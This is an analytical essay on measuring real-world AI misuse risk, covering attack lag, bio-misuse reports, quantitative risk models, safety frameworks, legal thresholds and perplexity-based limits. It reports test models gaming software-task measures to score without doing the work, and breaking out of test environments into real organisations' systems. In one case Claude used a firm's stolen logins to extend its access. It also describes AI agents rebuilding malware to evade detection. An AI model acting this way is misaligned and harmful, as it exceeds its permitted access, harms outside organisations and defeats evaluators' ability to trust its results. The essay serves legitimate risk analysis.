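AI's contribution to an attack can be unclear even after a thorough investigation. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage group that used AI at every stage of its operations and targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security products detected the group's malware, AI agents rebuilt it until it escaped detection.

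Espionage groups already replaced tools that defenders had learned to detect, so in this case AI sped up an existing practice. It is much harder to say how many of its victims the group could have broken into without AI.

To measure what AI added, investigators would need to know what the same attackers would have achieved without it. Anthropic tries to judge this in its own cases by looking at how much AI increased an attack's speed, scale and depth. These categories are sensible, but applying them still requires a guess about an attack that never happened. The amount stolen doesn't help, because it can depend more on the size of the database than on how skilled the attack was. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from one government agency, but that was the agency's full database.

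Public statements can give investigators far less information. Kobie reports that Britain's prime minister said an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had used AI. This claim could mean anything from a better-written phishing email to an agent that carried out the whole intrusion.

### How far attacks lag behind the best models

The events of 2026 allow a rough estimate of the delay between a skill appearing in the best models and criminals using AI on a large scale.

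| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts access to it |
| September | AI-assisted attacks begin to rise, by the UK agency's later account |
| October 23 | Epoch AI reports that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in hacking |
| November 3 | UK officials say exploitation has not yet risen in line with the discovery of flaws |
| November 24 | The UK agency reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September |

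The simplest estimate, the nearly five months from Mythos Preview's announcement to the start of September, is right only if the September attackers had a model as good as Mythos Preview, which they probably didn't. Mantell and Stewart report that in October the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index. That was above the 157 GPT-5.4 had scored in March, but still below two models from April, GPT-5.5 with 162 and Mythos Preview with 165. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests, so the gap could easily be a month or two longer or shorter.

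If open-weight models were also six to seven months behind in September, the best of them were about as good at hacking as the leading commercial models of February or March. Attackers who used older open models, as Loui describes, were further behind. Those who bought illegal access to commercial models could have used newer ones, but would have had to get past their safeguards.

The evidence therefore fits a delay of at least half a year between the best models gaining a capability and ordinary criminals getting it. But it doesn't prove that better open models caused the rise. Attack frameworks may have improved, illegal resellers may have cut their prices, or investigators may have become better at recognizing AI. The link would be more convincing if attacks rose again soon after open-weight models caught up with Mythos Preview, particularly if the attackers began using previously unknown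 flaws.

Official recognition adds to the delay. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that on November 3 experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the same agency said that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. The statements cover slightly different things, so they don't strictly conflict. But a company that waited for the second before improving its defenses would have started up to 12 weeks after the attacks began to increase, and more than seven months after Mythos Preview was announced.

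### Biology and the meaning of silence

Reports of biological misuse are much rarer and harder to interpret. Anthropic's September report includes five cases of people using its models in ways that could help develop biological weapons. The company withheld the countries, institutions and biological agents involved. According to The Next Web, the users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm.

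In one case from May, a user wanted help with a grant application for research at a military institute that would give a virus new properties. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told *The New York Times* that the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the work into a weapon. Some governments do such research for defensive purposes, so even a complete record of the conversation might not settle the question. After a network intrusion, by contrast, the network's owner can at least confirm that nobody had permission to be there.

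These cases also provide little evidence of biological skill, because a request shows what someone wanted from a model but not whether the answer was any good. Anthropic says that older models such as Claude Opus 4 were well below the level needed to help meaningfully with such work. Testers need controlled experiments, such as the laboratory trial with novices, to find out whether newer models can.

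The absence of known biological attacks is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose that, without AI, an attempt to make a biological weapon becomes known on average once every five years. The chance of a year with no known attempts is then about 82%. If AI doubled the rate, the chance would still be about 67%, so one quiet year does little to show whether AI has had that effect. It would take many quiet years to find out, and models change too quickly for that.

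A successful biological attack could be catastrophic, so waiting for more data is not an acceptable way to measure the danger. Defenders against hacking can learn from thousands of break-ins that do limited damage, but there is no comparable number of minor biological attacks to learn from.

### When the attacker is a model under test

In July 2026, an OpenAI system that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face. The system used GPT-5.6 Sol and another internal model. A month earlier, METR had tried to measure how long Sol could work on software tasks without help. Its estimates ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, because the model kept finding ways to score well without doing the work, and METR dismissed the range as meaningless. The break-in was unplanned, but it gave much clearer evidence than METR's estimates of what such a system could do to a real company.

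After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. On July 30 it reported finding three incidents in which Claude had reached real organizations' systems. In one incident, a mistake in the instructions for a hacking exercise led the model to target something outside the test, and its malicious code ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security firm, and Claude then used the firm's login details to gain further access.

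Two of the three organizations never noticed the intrusion. Anthropic had also missed the intrusions, the earliest of which dated from April. Three incidents are too few to estimate a detection rate, but if victims often overlook such break-ins, counts based on their reports are much too low.

Developers can more easily tell what AI contributed to a breach during testing than to other reported misuse, because they know which model was responsible and have a record of every step. The model may also be months away from release, in which case the breach can reveal a dangerous skill before criminals have access to it. Few other kinds of real-world evidence can serve as an early warning, and these incidents can do so only if the developer notices them and discloses them quickly.

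These incidents are still a poor basis for estimating a trend. Three in 141,006 runs can't be treated as a success rate, because most of those runs may never have given the model an opportunity to reach an outside system. The number of incidents also depends on how well developers isolate their tests, so better isolation next year should lower it even if models have become much better at breaking in.

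## Using the indicators in risk estimates, safety frameworks and law

Anthropic's three break-ins can't establish a trend, but they can still change a risk estimate if analysts have a way to weigh them against test scores and other evidence. Nuclear engineers and aviation regulators have worked with similarly patchy evidence for decades. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adapts those industries' methods to AI. The goal is to support statements such as "if a model scores above this level, we can be 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year".

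### From an attack scenario to a dollar figure

The method has six steps:

1. Analysts choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The categories for hacking allow 560 combinations, so the analysts keep a small representative set.
2. They break each scenario into the steps an attacker must complete.
3. They estimate the baseline, which is the risk when attackers get little or no help from AI.
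4. They choose key risk indicators, meaning measurements that can serve as evidence of how much AI helps.
5. Experts estimate how much an attacker would gain from a model at each level of the indicator.
6. A computer combines the estimates in a simulation.

For each scenario, the calculation is

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

These invented figures show why it helps to separate the four factors:

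| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $550,000 |
| Expected annual harm | $10 million | $29.7 million |

No factor rises by more than 50%, but the harm almost triples. An analyst who looked only at the success rate would expect the harm to rise by 50%.

An attacker has to get through every step, so the chance of success is the product of the success rates of the steps. If an attack has three steps with success rates of 90%, 90% and 20%, the overall rate is about 16%. A model that makes the first step certain raises the overall rate only to 18%, while one that raises the last step to 60% raises it to about 49%. The most informative indicator therefore measures skill at the step most likely to fail.

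In step five, experts imagine a model that can reliably do a given benchmark task and all easier ones, but usually fails at harder ones. They estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that model is to get into a company's network. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. The experts discuss their answers and estimate again. Each run of the simulation picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the harm. Many runs produce a spread of possible harms instead of a single figure.

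Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine hacking scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They asked 43 security experts to estimate AI's effect, and nine agreed to do so. One scenario alone, ransomware against small companies, required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five invented experts.

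The AI systems of late 2025 increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, top-level espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI seemed to reduce it. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which removed some of the worst outcomes from the average, so the reduction may be partly an artifact. Anthropic's later account of a Russian espionage group that used AI at every stage is also some evidence against the reduction, though that group may not belong in the top tier.

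The human and simulated experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the humans expected a much larger rise in total harm, more than ten times as large in some comparisons. The models also assume that attackers can get round all safeguards and that defenders don't improve. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which is clearly right given gaps this large. The breakdown into factors is still useful because it shows where experts disagree.

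### Why test scores fed the models

The method allows incident reports, red-teaming and uplift experiments as key risk indicators, but for the hacking scenarios the team used only two benchmarks, BountyBench and Cybench (a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks). Murray and colleagues explain that there were too few reports of AI-related incidents for statistical analysis, and that a report about an old model may reveal little about a new one. Red-teaming and uplift experiments give richer evidence, but they are expensive and cover only the models tested. A benchmark is cheap to run on every new model, and experts can also estimate the effect of scores that no model has reached yet.

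Incident reports did help the team set the baseline. Historical cases and crime statistics showed how often attackers had succeeded without much AI, and the team then used the benchmarks to decide how far to adjust those figures.

The team's rules for choosing benchmarks would exclude several of the best-known tests. The top models must still score well below the maximum on a benchmark, which rules out the original ExploitBench flaws now that GPT-6 Astra has scored 100%. The rules also exclude tests graded by another AI and discourage long lists of multiple-choice questions. That would leave out many biology tests, so applying the method to pathogens would probably require new tests. The scores must also reflect the model's best performance. If testers fail to elicit it, every scenario underestimates the harm, and Murray and colleagues expect uncertainty about this to outweigh every other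 input.

Real-world data can also be used to check a risk model's predictions. One of the ransomware models predicts that each attacker will carry out substantially more attacks once AI can do every BountyBench task. Murray and colleagues think companies that track cyberattacks would notice an increase of that size. If it never came, the risk model would need revising. A rise would be harder to interpret because AI models and attacks are changing together, so they recommend recording the best open-weight and best closed AI models at each point. The 30% to 100% increases in breaches that security firms reported in autumn 2026 are too broad for this check because they combine many kinds of attack.

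### What one misuse report is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a belief when new evidence arrives. In an example with invented numbers, analysts think there is a 30% chance that a model has a particular hacking skill. If it does, the chance of a public misuse report within a year is 30%. If it doesn't, there is still a 2% chance of a mistaken report, perhaps because investigators credit AI with a human's work.

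Of 1,000 such models, about 300 would have the skill, and 90 of those would produce a report. The other 700 would lack it, but 14 would produce a report anyway. Of these 104 reports, 90 would be correct, so a report raises the analysts' belief that a model has the skill from 30% to about 87%. Of the 896 models with no report, 210 would have the skill, so the lack of a report lowers that belief only to about 23%.

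A report is strong evidence here because it is 15 times as likely if the skill is present. Silence is only 1.4 times as likely if the skill is absent, since most skilled models go unreported too. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Belief after a report | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 23% |
| Mistaken reports are five times as common (0.10) | 56% | 25% |
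| Reports reveal most skilled models (0.90) | 95% | 4% |
| Analysts start at 5% instead of 30% | 44% | 4% |

A lack of reports is strongly reassuring only when reporting is very good. In the last row, the belief after seeing no reports is low mainly because it started low.

Analysts can add a benchmark to the same calculation. Suppose that 90% of models with the skill pass a test, and only 10% of models without it do. A model that fails the test has about a 5% chance of having the skill. A year without misuse reports lowers that chance only to about 3%, while a misuse report raises it to about 42%. If there is such a report, the developer should check whether the testers got the model's best performance, because the report conflicts with the test result.

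Analysts will get the wrong estimate if they count the same evidence twice. Two independent reports would raise the original 30% to about 99%, but two news stories about one break-in should raise it only to 87%. Years without a report can also be double-counted. Four such years would cut the estimate to about 10% if each year were independent, but safeguards that hide a skill in the first year may well hide it in the fourth.

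### Test failures and real requests

Yu and colleagues propose a simpler way to combine tests with usage data when the question is how often a deployed model will give a harmful answer:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

They applied this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, using a public collection of real chat logs. The model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those for hateful or toxic content. These rates are similar, but people asked for hateful or toxic content nearly three times as often. The expected number of harmful answers per million requests of all kinds was therefore about 11 for self-harm and 69 for hateful or toxic content.

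The formula estimates exposure to harmful answers, so it can't show how skilled a model is at causing harm. It also makes rare catastrophes look trivial. Suppose one request in ten million seeks help with a pandemic pathogen and the model answers half of them. The result is 0.05 harmful answers per million requests, less than 0.5% of the self-harm figure. Yu and colleagues recommend multiplying likelihood by severity, but only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed distinguish levels of severity.

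### What triggers a safety measure

Companies make most of their safety decisions without full risk models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a simpler approach in which developers use their safety frameworks to name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. When an assessment finds one of those capabilities, the framework calls for stronger protection.

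*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks, as they stood in 2025, on 65 criteria taken largely from older high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was highest at 34%. The scores cover written commitments, and a company may do more or less in practice. The table shows the study's findings for the three largest American developers.

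| Company | Main trigger | Evidence from outside fixed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tiered capability thresholds, with testing at set times and after set increases in computing | Under stronger protections, the company must say in advance what evidence would show that risk remains acceptable |
| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" capability levels | Usage monitoring is a safeguard, and the speed of AI research is a trigger |
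| Google DeepMind | "Critical Capability Levels" | Monitoring after release may lead to changes in safeguards |

These triggers are capabilities, so a rise in users, sales or reported attacks doesn't set them off by itself. Ten of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for monitoring outside changes in risk, such as attackers becoming more skilled. Nine scored 10% or less for having a process to identify new kinds of risk after release.

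OpenAI's trigger for AI self-improvement is an exception because it measures real work. The company would reach it if AI helped produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months. Research output is much harder to fake than a test score, but by the time the trigger is met, the company has already had several months of extremely fast progress. Google DeepMind also considers its own success in speeding up AI research when it assesses risk.

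Anthropic's 2025 framework also allowed outside evidence to weaken safeguards. If another developer released a model with a dangerous capability and without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its model would add little to the total risk. That may be true of each company separately, but if several companies reason this way, each can use another's release to justify weaker safeguards.

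In 2026 the companies used real-world evidence more than their formal triggers imply. OpenAI wrote a new test after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic adjusted its misuse filters after studying the accounts it had banned. Incidents therefore shape which tests companies run and which safeguards they build, even where only a capability assessment can trigger the strongest measures. A sensible rule would have companies tighten safeguards immediately after a confirmed attack, regardless of benchmark results, but not relax them just because a year passed without one.

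There is much less real-world evidence to use for biology. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. It already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as reaching the lower threshold, which concerns weapons that are not novel. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgment about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

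That doubt seems reasonable, because a test can show that today's model falls short without showing whether the next one will improve gradually or suddenly. Usage data wouldn't settle this, because customers can't use the next model yet. Testing more often during training would help, and so would setting the threshold well below the dangerous level. But if a skill can appear between two tests, even a wide margin may not be enough.

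### Ten thousand business users and $500 million

Two major laws use the size of a business to help decide which developers have extra duties. One is the EU's AI Act, which, as adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate other models after considering a list of criteria. One criterion is whether a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

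The business-user count measures how widely a model is used, not what it can do. A mediocre writing assistant could easily reach 10,000 businesses, while Claude Mythos Preview went to far fewer. Reach matters for harm because a fault in a widely used model affects more people. The Act's list also includes benchmark results and the computing used in training, so the Commission doesn't have to judge a model by its popularity. Once a model is in the group, its developer has to evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

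California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses revenue in a similar way. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the framework must cover models used only inside the company. Smaller frontier developers still have to report critical safety incidents.

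The revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of the fullest set of rules, and it is easy to check because companies already keep accounts. But it would be a poor measure of AI capability. OpenAI's 2022 revenue was far below $500 million, so the threshold would not have covered OpenAI when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Using the previous year's revenue also delays coverage of a fast-growing company by up to 12 months.

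A company can also be hard to hold to account even when it is easy to identify. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation when the framework is vague. The maximum fine per violation is also small compared with the revenue of a company like Anthropic, which took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

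These thresholds are reasonable ways to choose whom to regulate, as long as nobody treats a company below them as harmless.

### Perplexity as a limit

Developers have sales and user counts only after they release a model, but they can measure how well it predicts text during training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes that companies use this measure, called perplexity, to compare models and set shared safety standards. He argues that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. If so, better prediction should track AI progress in general.

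To measure perplexity, testers give the model text it hasn't seen and record the probability, p, that it assigned to each word fragment that actually came next. Then

loss = average of −ln(p), and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gives every correct fragment a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely options. Lower loss and perplexity are better.

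According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the correct fragment of text rose from 37% to 47%. This small change covers several years of major progress, so regulators would have to set any limit on loss to within a few hundredths.

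Under Pachocki's plan, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and wouldn't cross each limit until they could monitor AI behavior well enough. On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called more broadly for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want companies to put safeguards in place before each step up in ability. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve.

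Perplexity is useful as an early indicator because developers can measure it before a model has any customers, and it doesn't depend on a short list of tasks that the best models will soon finish. It also reflects improvements that the laws' computing thresholds miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes someone at METR who prefers it to computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing more efficiently.

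Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after its first stage of training. But loss leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems.

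Kaplan's best evidence is that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability, as The Rupture Brief reports. The difference in scores comes from what happened after the first stage of training. A limit on loss alone would have treated the two models the same, although o1 was one of the first reasoning models. Kaplan also warns that companies under such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

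Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the same share applied to the whole frontier, the index would still rise by about 7 points a year under a strict limit, compared with 14 recently. Ivanov isn't sure that the result transfers to closed models. Progress could also be faster, because companies would move money and researchers to unrestricted methods.

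The published figures also can't be compared between companies. Each company tests its models on its own private code, which keeps the answers out of training data, but a loss of 0.80 at OpenAI could therefore indicate a stronger or weaker model than 0.80 at Anthropic. Companies split text into fragments differently too, which changes the average loss per fragment. A company that wanted to stay under a limit could choose harder code for its test, and nobody outside would know.

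Perplexity, like a general capability index, can't show which of a model's skills have become dangerous. How well a model predicts code is probably related to its hacking ability, but it is almost no evidence of whether the model can guide a beginner through laboratory work. A limit on perplexity could still slow many skills at once, which may be its main attraction.

Kaplan's post calls for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, which neither OpenAI essay proposes. Evaluators could run every company's models on the same hidden text and report the loss per character, which would make the scores comparable and much harder to manipulate. They would need access to unreleased models, which would also let them run hacking and biology tests.
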